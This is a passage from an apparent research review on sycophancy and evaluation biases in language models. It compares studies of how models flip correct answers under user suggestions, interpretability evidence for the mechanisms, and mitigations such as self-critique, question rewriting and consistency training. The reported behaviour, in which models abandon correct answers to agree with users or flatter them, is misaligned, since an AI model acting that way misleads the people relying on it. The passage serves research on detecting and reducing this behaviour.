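| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 of 3,173 (0.3%) | 5,953 of 12,686 (46.9%) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 of 3,987 (1.6%) | 5,222 of 16,458 (31.7%) |
| Mistral 7B | 95 of 1,437 (6.6%) | 5,626 of 11,290 (49.8%) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 of 3,707 (7.6%) | 7,146 of 11,046 (64.7%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,580 of 10,248 (54.4%) | 3,677 of 15,583 (23.6%) |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that post-training largely creates the susceptibility to these cues. They directly compare the number of flips in base and post-trained models, which exaggerates the difference because the base models had far fewer correct answers to begin with. But the percentage of correct answers that flipped still differs greatly.

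A study of push can reach a different conclusion than a study of flips, because a base model that never flips might still move a long way towards the suggestion. If post-training raises a model's gap from 1 to 5 and its push from 1.5 to 3, the model stops flipping, so a study of flips would report that post-training had fixed the problem even though suggestions now influence the model twice as much.

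Yao and colleagues use this distinction to reconcile the two studies, but it isn't enough by itself. They found that base models flip more often than post-trained ones after a single suggestion, while Gupta and colleagues found that most base models flip far less often. Both studies counted flips, and they have four model families in common.

The prompt format is a more likely explanation. On MMLU questions with a suggested answer, Gupta and colleagues could count only 159 cases for Llama's base model, compared with 971 for the post-trained one. Yao and colleagues used a simpler format and measured nearly equal MMLU accuracies for the two models, 64% and 67%. Gupta and colleagues' format probably hid much of what the base model knew. A model that gave the same letter to every question would sometimes be right and would never change its answer, so some of the apparent resistance may be a failure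 to do the task.

Their internal measurements make the two studies easier to reconcile. They tested whether a base model's internal state could distinguish the prompts on which its post-trained version flipped from those on which it resisted, using a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. When the cue was a suggested answer, the base models scored 0.70 with the cue in the prompt and 0.54 without it. Adding the other cues barely changed the score. Base models' internal states therefore do reflect an explicit suggestion, the kind of cue that Yao and colleagues studied, but barely reflect the subtler ones.

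The studies also agree on when the biases arise. Gupta and colleagues found that OLMo 2 flipped 5.3% of known answers as a base model and 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, and that the internal signal hardly changed after that stage.

Qwen2.5, the exception in the table, shows that a base model is not always free of assistant training. Its developers used post-trained models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. This might explain why the base model behaves like an assistant, but Gupta and colleagues could not test that.

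### Is sycophancy ordinary updating?

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira and colleagues argue that researchers pay too much attention to the user. Models revise their answers in light of any information in the prompt, including the user's opinion. On this view, sycophancy occurs when a model gives that opinion more weight than it deserves.

Researchers gave two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) and two Claude models (Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) questions that the models could answer, along with a claim supporting a plausible wrong option. The models followed credible sources more often than they followed the user, and followed the user more often than a neutral third party. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record, such as a higher share of correct answers to earlier questions. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong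 answers, models that changed their answer chose the source's more often than the user's.

In another test, the model was told either that the user would see its answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. This is evidence against the idea that models agree strategically to please whoever will see the answer. It doesn't rule out approval as the original cause, because a habit learned through approval can persist when the user won't see the answer. Both versions of the prompt also stated that only correctness would count, which may have weakened any tendency to please the user.

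To test whether the two behaviours share parts of the model, the researchers looked for the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that most supported sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They set 1,000 of them to zero, about one in ten million of all the weights. Sycophancy fell, including on new questions and wordings, while general abilities stayed nearly the same. But the models also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources.

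They then repeated the search using only examples in which the model followed a reliable source. About a third of the 1,000 selected weights were the same as in the sycophancy search. Repeating the sycophancy search with different examples gave an overlap of 70 to 85%, so sycophancy and following a reliable source share many but not all of the weights they depend on.

The updating account explains the response to a single suggestion fairly well. Under Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence changes the log-odds by the same amount regardless of prior certainty. Yao and colleagues found roughly this pattern. The suggestion's effect on the log-odds varied by at most a factor of two or three between a model's least and most certain answers, while the gap between the competing answers grew much more.

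This explanation fits conversations less well. When the user replied with "I think the answer is" and a wrong option, post-trained models switched answers on 61 to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. In the chat format, the released Mistral model's answer typically led by 14 to 16 units, yet the model gave up nearly all of its most certain answers. If answering first did not greatly reduce that lead, the user's unsupported remark had the same effect as evidence favoring the wrong option by more than a million to one. Yao and colleagues call this compliance. Qwen2.5's released model behaved more reasonably, giving up only about a quarter of its most certain answers.

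Calling a response excessive requires a standard for how far a model should move. *BASIL* provides one with its rational estimate, but it relies on artificially generated evidence and acknowledges that some of this evidence may not support the intended conclusion.

The updating account is also compatible with the other two, because it describes what a model does with a claim, while they concern which stage of training taught it to do so. Pretraining could teach a model to use information in the prompt, and post-training could then teach it to give the user's opinions too much weight.

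### One mechanism or several

Researchers need a model's weights to study what happens inside it, so nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They often compare the model's average internal state when it shows a behaviour with its average state when it doesn't. The difference is a direction, which they can add to the model's state to strengthen the behaviour or subtract to weaken it.

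Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues used this method in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) and found separate directions for sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement. They could strengthen or weaken each without affecting the others. This fits Shapira and colleagues' pruning experiment, which showed no consistent link between deference on facts and social sycophancy.

Gupta and colleagues found a direction for each of their cues. Subtracting it corrected 7 to 20% of the flips, while subtracting a random direction corrected less than 5%. The similarity between directions depended on the model. Four of the cues had cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.85 in Qwen2.5, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated, but the same four averaged 0.07 in Llama 3.1. In Llama, the directions for a user's suggestion and for an invented earlier answer from the assistant were partly opposed,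 although both cues pull the model towards a stated answer.

They conclude that the biases are distinct, but their experiments show considerable overlap in effect. In Llama, the matching direction corrected 29.2% of flips, the direction for a different cue corrected 21.9%, and a random direction corrected 0.8%. In Qwen2.5, the figures were 18.5%, 13.3% and 4.4%. In both models, the direction for a different cue corrected about three quarters as many flips as the matching one. The cues may start in different parts of the network and later affect some of the same steps.

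In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced these steps in three models. They chose science questions that each model answered correctly without a user's opinion but incorrectly after the user gave one. They then copied the model's internal state from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time, to see at which layers this restored the correct answer.

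In Llama 3.1 8B, the opinion began to affect the final position in the prompt around layer 12, while the model selected its answer from layer 17 onwards. Joswin and colleagues had also placed the change at layer 17 in this model, but they used a logit lens, which detects information only once it is in a form the model could output. It therefore did not detect the opinion when it first arrived in another form.

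A small set of attention heads, the separate units that compute attention within a layer, carried the opinion. Switching off a few of these heads removed most of the sycophancy in Llama and hardly changed its accuracy on the plain questions. In Mistral and Gemma, the opinion was spread over more heads. When Llama answered without lettered options, eight of the ten most important heads were the same.

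A bare "Are you sure?" involved different heads, which suppressed the original answer and promoted another. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) had noted that no earlier study divided sycophantic agreement into subtypes, and this result suggests that there are at least two. It also supports Yao and colleagues' distinction between deferring to a claim and capitulating to an objection, but the boundary is slightly different. The heads that carried an opinion in a single message also carried it when the user named an alternative later in the conversation, so the difference depended on whether the user named an answer, not on when they did.

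These experiments cannot establish whether all five biases share a mechanism. Gupta and colleagues left out position bias because its test uses a judge's verdict instead of a multiple-choice answer, and they did not use longer answers or reported majorities as cues. Kumar and Chopra's interventions suppressed authority bias but left much of the sycophancy in place, which suggests that even closely related biases are partly separate.

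The directions may also change when a model reasons before it answers, as many current models do. In a pilot experiment by Gupta and colleagues, the directions were much weaker when models reasoned first, and largely unrelated to those found when they answered immediately.

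## General methods for reducing the biases

The biases overlap only partly inside a model, so a method that removes one may leave the others in place. For example, judging answers in both orders addresses only position bias, and controlling for length only verbosity bias. Other methods aim to reduce several biases at once by changing the prompt, training the model further or altering its internal state while it runs.

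### Fairer or only more stubborn

A method can lower a model's flip rate by making the model ignore all suggestions, including correct ones. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and the user then suggests a wrong answer to each of those 70 and the right answer to each of the other 30.

| Model | Wrong suggestions accepted | Right suggestions accepted | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
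| Original | 40% | 60% | 60 |
| Stubborn | 10% | 10% | 66 |
| Discerning | 10% | 60% | 81 |

The stubborn and discerning models have the same flip rate on a test that includes only wrong suggestions. The final score is also a poor guide, because the stubborn model scores higher than the original, and a model that never changed an answer would score 70. A better measure is the share of right suggestions accepted minus the share of wrong ones accepted, which is 20 points for the original model, 0 for the stubborn one and 50 for the discerning one.

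Training that only makes a model prefer its own answer more strongly over the alternatives makes it resist valid corrections as well as wrong suggestions. A fairer model would give less weight to unsupported claims and as much weight to good evidence as before.

Such overcorrection does happen. When Vijjini and colleagues told GPT-5 agents not to let rank influence them, the agents became almost impossible to persuade. In the FIGS benchmark, an instruction to put accuracy first made assistants less sycophantic but colder.

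### Warnings, self-critique and trained critics

The method that takes the least computation is to warn a judge model about a bias before it compares the answers, which only lengthens the prompt. Yin and colleagues compared such warnings with two kinds of critique. In self-critique, the judge gives a verdict, checks it for signs of a named bias and then decides again. In the other kind, a separate model with 8 billion parameters, trained to detect bias, critiques the verdict, and the judge reconsiders. Either kind of critique adds two model calls to each verdict.

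The researchers tested three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4) on seven biases, with 500 items for each. The table shows the change in percentage points, averaged over the three judges. The change is in accuracy for every bias except position, where it is in consistency between the two orders.

| Bias | Warning | Self-critique | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | +1.6 | +2.2 | −10.8 |
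| Verbosity | −0.1 | +6.9 | +6.3 |
| Bandwagon | +2.5 | +4.1 | +2.1 |
| Positive tone | +2.2 | +3.4 | +2.2 |
| Authority | +15.7 | +10.5 | +6.5 |
| Confident wording | +2.4 | +2.5 | −0.7 |
| Formatting | −0.6 | +2.4 | −2.1 |

Self-critique helped in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias. The exception was gpt-oss-120b on position, where consistency fell from 80.0% to 78.2%. Three of the 20 gains are below one point, which is too small to mean much when the paper gives Claude's consistency with self-critique as 91.8% in one table and 92.6% in another. Warnings helped in 13 combinations and made the bias worse in seven, including all three for formatting.

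The trained critic learned from examples of the first four biases in the table. On the three new biases, it made the judges worse in five of nine cases, which Yin and colleagues attribute to poor generalization. Poor generalization cannot be the whole explanation, because the critic also made all three judges less consistent on position bias, which was in its training data. Gemma's consistency, for example, fell from 83.7% to 60.4%.

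A judge model can critique itself without a prompt that names the bias, but it then misses more. Asking Claude only about "any systematic bias", instead of naming the bias, reduced the gain on verbosity from 4.6 points to 0.8 and on authority from 5.6 to 2.0. On position and positive tone, the general question worked as well as the specific one.

Authority is the only bias on which the warning beat self-critique for every judge. Claude made 106 errors on these items without help. The warning corrected 62 of them (58.5%), and self-critique corrected 28 (26.4%). When self-critique failed, Claude typically recognized that the citation was fake and the claim false, but still found no bias in its verdict. One question was what link Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper on autism had confirmed. Claude noted in its critique that the paper was fraudulent, then defended the answer that cited it because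 that answer addressed the question more directly.

The judge can easily make this mistake because the critique prompt has it check whether bias influenced the verdict, rather than whether the verdict is correct, and answer "no" in ambiguous cases. The warning avoids this problem because the judge reads the instruction to disregard references before it has a verdict to defend.

These gains are weak evidence that judges became better at weighing sources, because only the wrong answers carried citations and the warning may just have made judges avoid answers with citations. A fair test would also add genuine references to correct answers and check whether judges still give those answers credit.

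### Rubrics, reasoning and combined prompts

Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared nine general strategies for improving verdicts, unlike warnings and critiques, which target a named bias. The strategies include step-by-step reasoning, a scoring rubric and a vote among several runs. In one combined strategy, the judge reasons step by step and scores five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness. The judge does this in both answer orders and calls a tie if the verdicts differ.

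The table shows agreement with the reference verdicts on two benchmarks. MT-Bench contains ordinary pairs of answers, labeled with human preferences. In each LLMBar pair, one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing.

| Judge | MT-Bench, plain prompt | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, plain prompt | LLMBar, step by step | LLMBar, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
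| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |

The combined strategy clearly helped Claude and Gemini Flash on MT-Bench. It cost about $0.001 per comparison with Flash, a fifteenth of the price with Claude. On LLMBar, it made three of the five judges worse. Judging in both orders turns every disagreement between the two verdicts into a tie, which is always an error when one answer is clearly better. Step-by-step reasoning needs only one call and did not lower any judge's score on LLMBar.

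A strategy can improve a judge's agreement with people without reducing its biases. The combined strategy raised Claude's agreement on MT-Bench by 11.5 points, but its preference for Markdown formatting also rose, from 0.68 to 0.73 on a scale where 0 means no preference. Reasoning alone lowered that preference to 0.49. None of the strategies reduced verbosity bias in every judge. Soumik's set of truncated answers can be used to check for overcorrection, because a judge that no longer favors padding should still prefer a complete answer to a truncated one.

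### Unlisted biases and panels of judges

A warning can cover only a bias that someone has already identified. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for others. A large "teacher" model rewrites wrong answers so that they appeal to a known bias. The judge under test compares them with the right answers and explains its choices. The teacher reads the judge's explanations for its mistakes and proposes new biases that might have caused them. It then rewrites wrong answers in a separate test set to appeal to each proposed bias, and the bias joins the list of known biases if the judge's error rate rises.

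The search found 14 to 48 biases, such as a preference for novel information, in each of seven open models. Adding these biases raised the error rate by an average of 6.9 percentage points. Some may be noise, because any increase in the error rate was enough for a bias to count. Lai and colleagues report that training judges on preference data built from these biases reduced them. Because the method alters only wrong answers, this training could also teach a judge to penalize novelty where it is a merit.

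A panel of judges does not make such lists unnecessary, because averaging cannot remove a bias that the judges share.

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to separate quality from shared biases without knowing the correct scores. They start from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores, which shows how two judges' scores are related once the scores of all the others are taken into account. They then write this matrix, Θ, as

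Θ = S − L

S has few non-zero entries and describes direct links between particular judges. L describes a few hidden factors that influence many judges at once, such as the answer's quality or length. The method treats the strongest factor as quality and weights the judges accordingly. On 12 benchmarks, it reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining scores.

The method assumes that the strongest factor is quality, which may be wrong. If most of the judges avoid answers with citations, as judges from 2026 tend to do, the method could treat that avoidance as a sign of quality. *CARE* suggests using a small set of answers scored by people to identify the right factor, which would require some human work in addition to running several judges.

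### Turning a statement into a question

A prompt to an assistant can remove the user's opinion instead of warning against it. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and turned each into ten statements with the same content, such as "I believe couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds". Two judge models scored replies from GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for agreement, flattery and similar features.

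Replies to questions showed almost no sycophancy. Sycophancy was 24 percentage points higher in replies to statements, and it was highest when the user was "convinced" of the claim. The researchers therefore had the models turn statements into questions before answering. In the one-step version, the assistant first repeats the user's statement as a question and then answers it. In the two-step version, a separate call rewrites the statement as a question, and the assistant receives only that question.

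The paper reports its results as coefficients on a log-odds scale, which the last column of the table converts into odds.

| Method | Coefficient | Odds of a higher sycophancy score, divided by |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.13 | 1 |
| Instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 | 1.9 |
| Question, one step | 0.16 | 2.6 |
| Question, two steps | −0.55 | 5.4 |

Both versions worked better than the instruction, which in turn worked better than changing "I believe" to "the user believes". The two-step version probably works best because the assistant never receives the opinion, so it has nothing to agree with. However, this version requires an extra model call, and the assistant also doesn't receive anything else the rewriting leaves out.

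None of the 40 questions had a correct answer, so the experiment cannot show whether rewriting makes factual answers more accurate or overcorrects by removing a valid correction. Dubois and colleagues tested only single messages and warn that rewriting could change what a user meant, or make a reply noncommittal when the user needs clear guidance. The rewritten question needs to keep any symptom or reason that the user reported along with an opinion.

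### Training on synthetic examples

Training can change the model itself, which avoids having to adjust every prompt. In 2023, Wei and colleagues built training examples from 17 public datasets of labelled text. They turned each label into a true or false claim, for instance that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. An invented user agreed or disagreed with the claim, and the model had to judge whether the claim was true. The user's opinion was unrelated to the truth, so the model could do well only by ignoring it.

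This method works only if the model can correctly classify the claims as true or false. Otherwise the correct answers look random, and the model may learn to guess whenever a user states an opinion. The researchers therefore tested each model on 100,000 claims without opinions and dropped those it got wrong. They mixed five parts of the remaining examples with one part ordinary training data. The model with 8 billion parameters took 20 minutes to train on 64 chips, and the one with 540 billion took six hours on 512 chips.

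After the training, the models matched users' opinions on questions without a correct answer 4.7 to 10.0% less often. All but the smallest model also rejected nearly every incorrect sum that a user endorsed, although the training had included no mathematics. The smallest model agreed with every incorrect sum. The models' scores on two standard benchmarks of general ability did not decline.

Wei and colleagues did not test whether the trained models still agree with a user who is right. They considered using correct sums, but the models could not reliably recognize these even without an opinion in the prompt. Overcorrection is a particular concern because every invented user in the training data is a professor with a doctorate in linguistics, and the prompt presents the claims as being about linguistics. Training on these data thus teaches a model that an expert's view of their own field carries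 no information.

### Consistency training

Consistency training uses the model's own answer to the prompt without the cue as the target, so it doesn't need the correct labels that Wei and colleagues relied on. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) first had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer questions without a cue. They then added a sentence in which the user suggested a randomly chosen option, and trained the model to give its original answer and reasoning anyway. They used 10,000 such examples and 10,000 ordinary instructions.

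The training used only suggested answers as cues, but the researchers also tested eight others. For most cues, the table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the model chose a particular wrong answer when the cue was present. For "Are you sure?" and the order of answers, it shows the percentage of answers that changed. The control model had the same amount of further training on its own answers, without any cues.

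| Cue | Before | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Wrongly labelled example | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Irrelevant fact about an option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two answers | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The average effect of the untrained cues fell by 16 points, about 5 of which came from further training of any kind. Position bias hardly changed. Chua and colleagues suggest that this is because answers must appear in some order, and there is no added text for the model to ignore. Training with many wordings of the suggestion reduced bias on untrained cues by 37%, compared with 20% for a single wording.

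Accuracy without cues fell slightly, from 62.9% to 61.5%, but it fell as much in the control model, so consistency training was not the cause. Accuracy fell further, from 52.4% to 45.0%, on tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistake. This suggests that the model had begun to ignore some of what users wrote even when the task depended on it.

Choosing the suggestions at random prevents the model from learning to oppose the user, but the model can still learn to ignore the user. Suppose the model gets 40% of four-option questions wrong. A random suggestion is right a quarter of the time, so 10% of the examples train the model to keep a wrong answer when the user has suggested the right one. Ignoring suggestions is sensible when they are random, but real users are right more often than chance, so a model that ignores them too will reject some valid corrections. The tests would not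 detect this, because all the suggested answers were wrong and the researchers asked "Are you sure?" only after correct answers.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied the method to newer models and added a version that works on activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a prompt. For the words that the prompts with and without the cue have in common at the end, this version minimizes

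loss = average of ‖h(with cue) − h₀(without cue)‖²

Here h is the activation in the model being trained, h₀ is the activation in the original model, and the average covers all layers and shared words. The model learns to process the question as if the cue were absent, without any training on answers.

| Model | Resists wrong suggestions: before | Trained on answers | Trained on activations | MMLU accuracy: before | Trained on answers | Trained on activations |
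|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

Both versions clearly helped the Gemma models, but Gemini was already fairly resistant and gained little. The source of the target answers mattered more for Gemini. When the researchers trained it on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, its MMLU accuracy fell to 66.4% and its resistance to 81.4%. Developers who use consistency training therefore have to generate new targets for every model, which takes computing time but needs no human labels.

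The MMLU scores show that the models kept most of their knowledge, but MMLU questions contain no user suggestions, so the scores cannot show whether the models still accept good ones. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn to ignore too much. They also say that the user prefers a wrong answer in the training prompts. If every prompt was like this, a model could do well in training by rejecting whatever the user suggested, and it would also score well on a test that contained only wrong suggestions.

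### Steering the internal state

Developers can also change a model's activations while it runs, usually by subtracting a direction associated with a bias. This corrected only 7 to 20% of flips in experiments by Gupta and colleagues.

Replacing the activations outright has a larger effect. Irpan and colleagues recorded the activations of the small model Gemma 2 2B on a question without a cue, then copied them into its run on the same question with the cue. Resistance to wrong suggestions rose from 49% to 86% when they replaced the activations at every layer, and to 65% when they replaced them at only one. The method is more useful as an experiment than as a remedy, because anyone who has the prompt without the cue could send that to the model instead.

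Changes to a model's internals can also overcorrect. When Shapira and colleagues removed weights that supported sycophancy, the models became less willing to accept reliable corrections. Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed, so they would not have revealed this problem.
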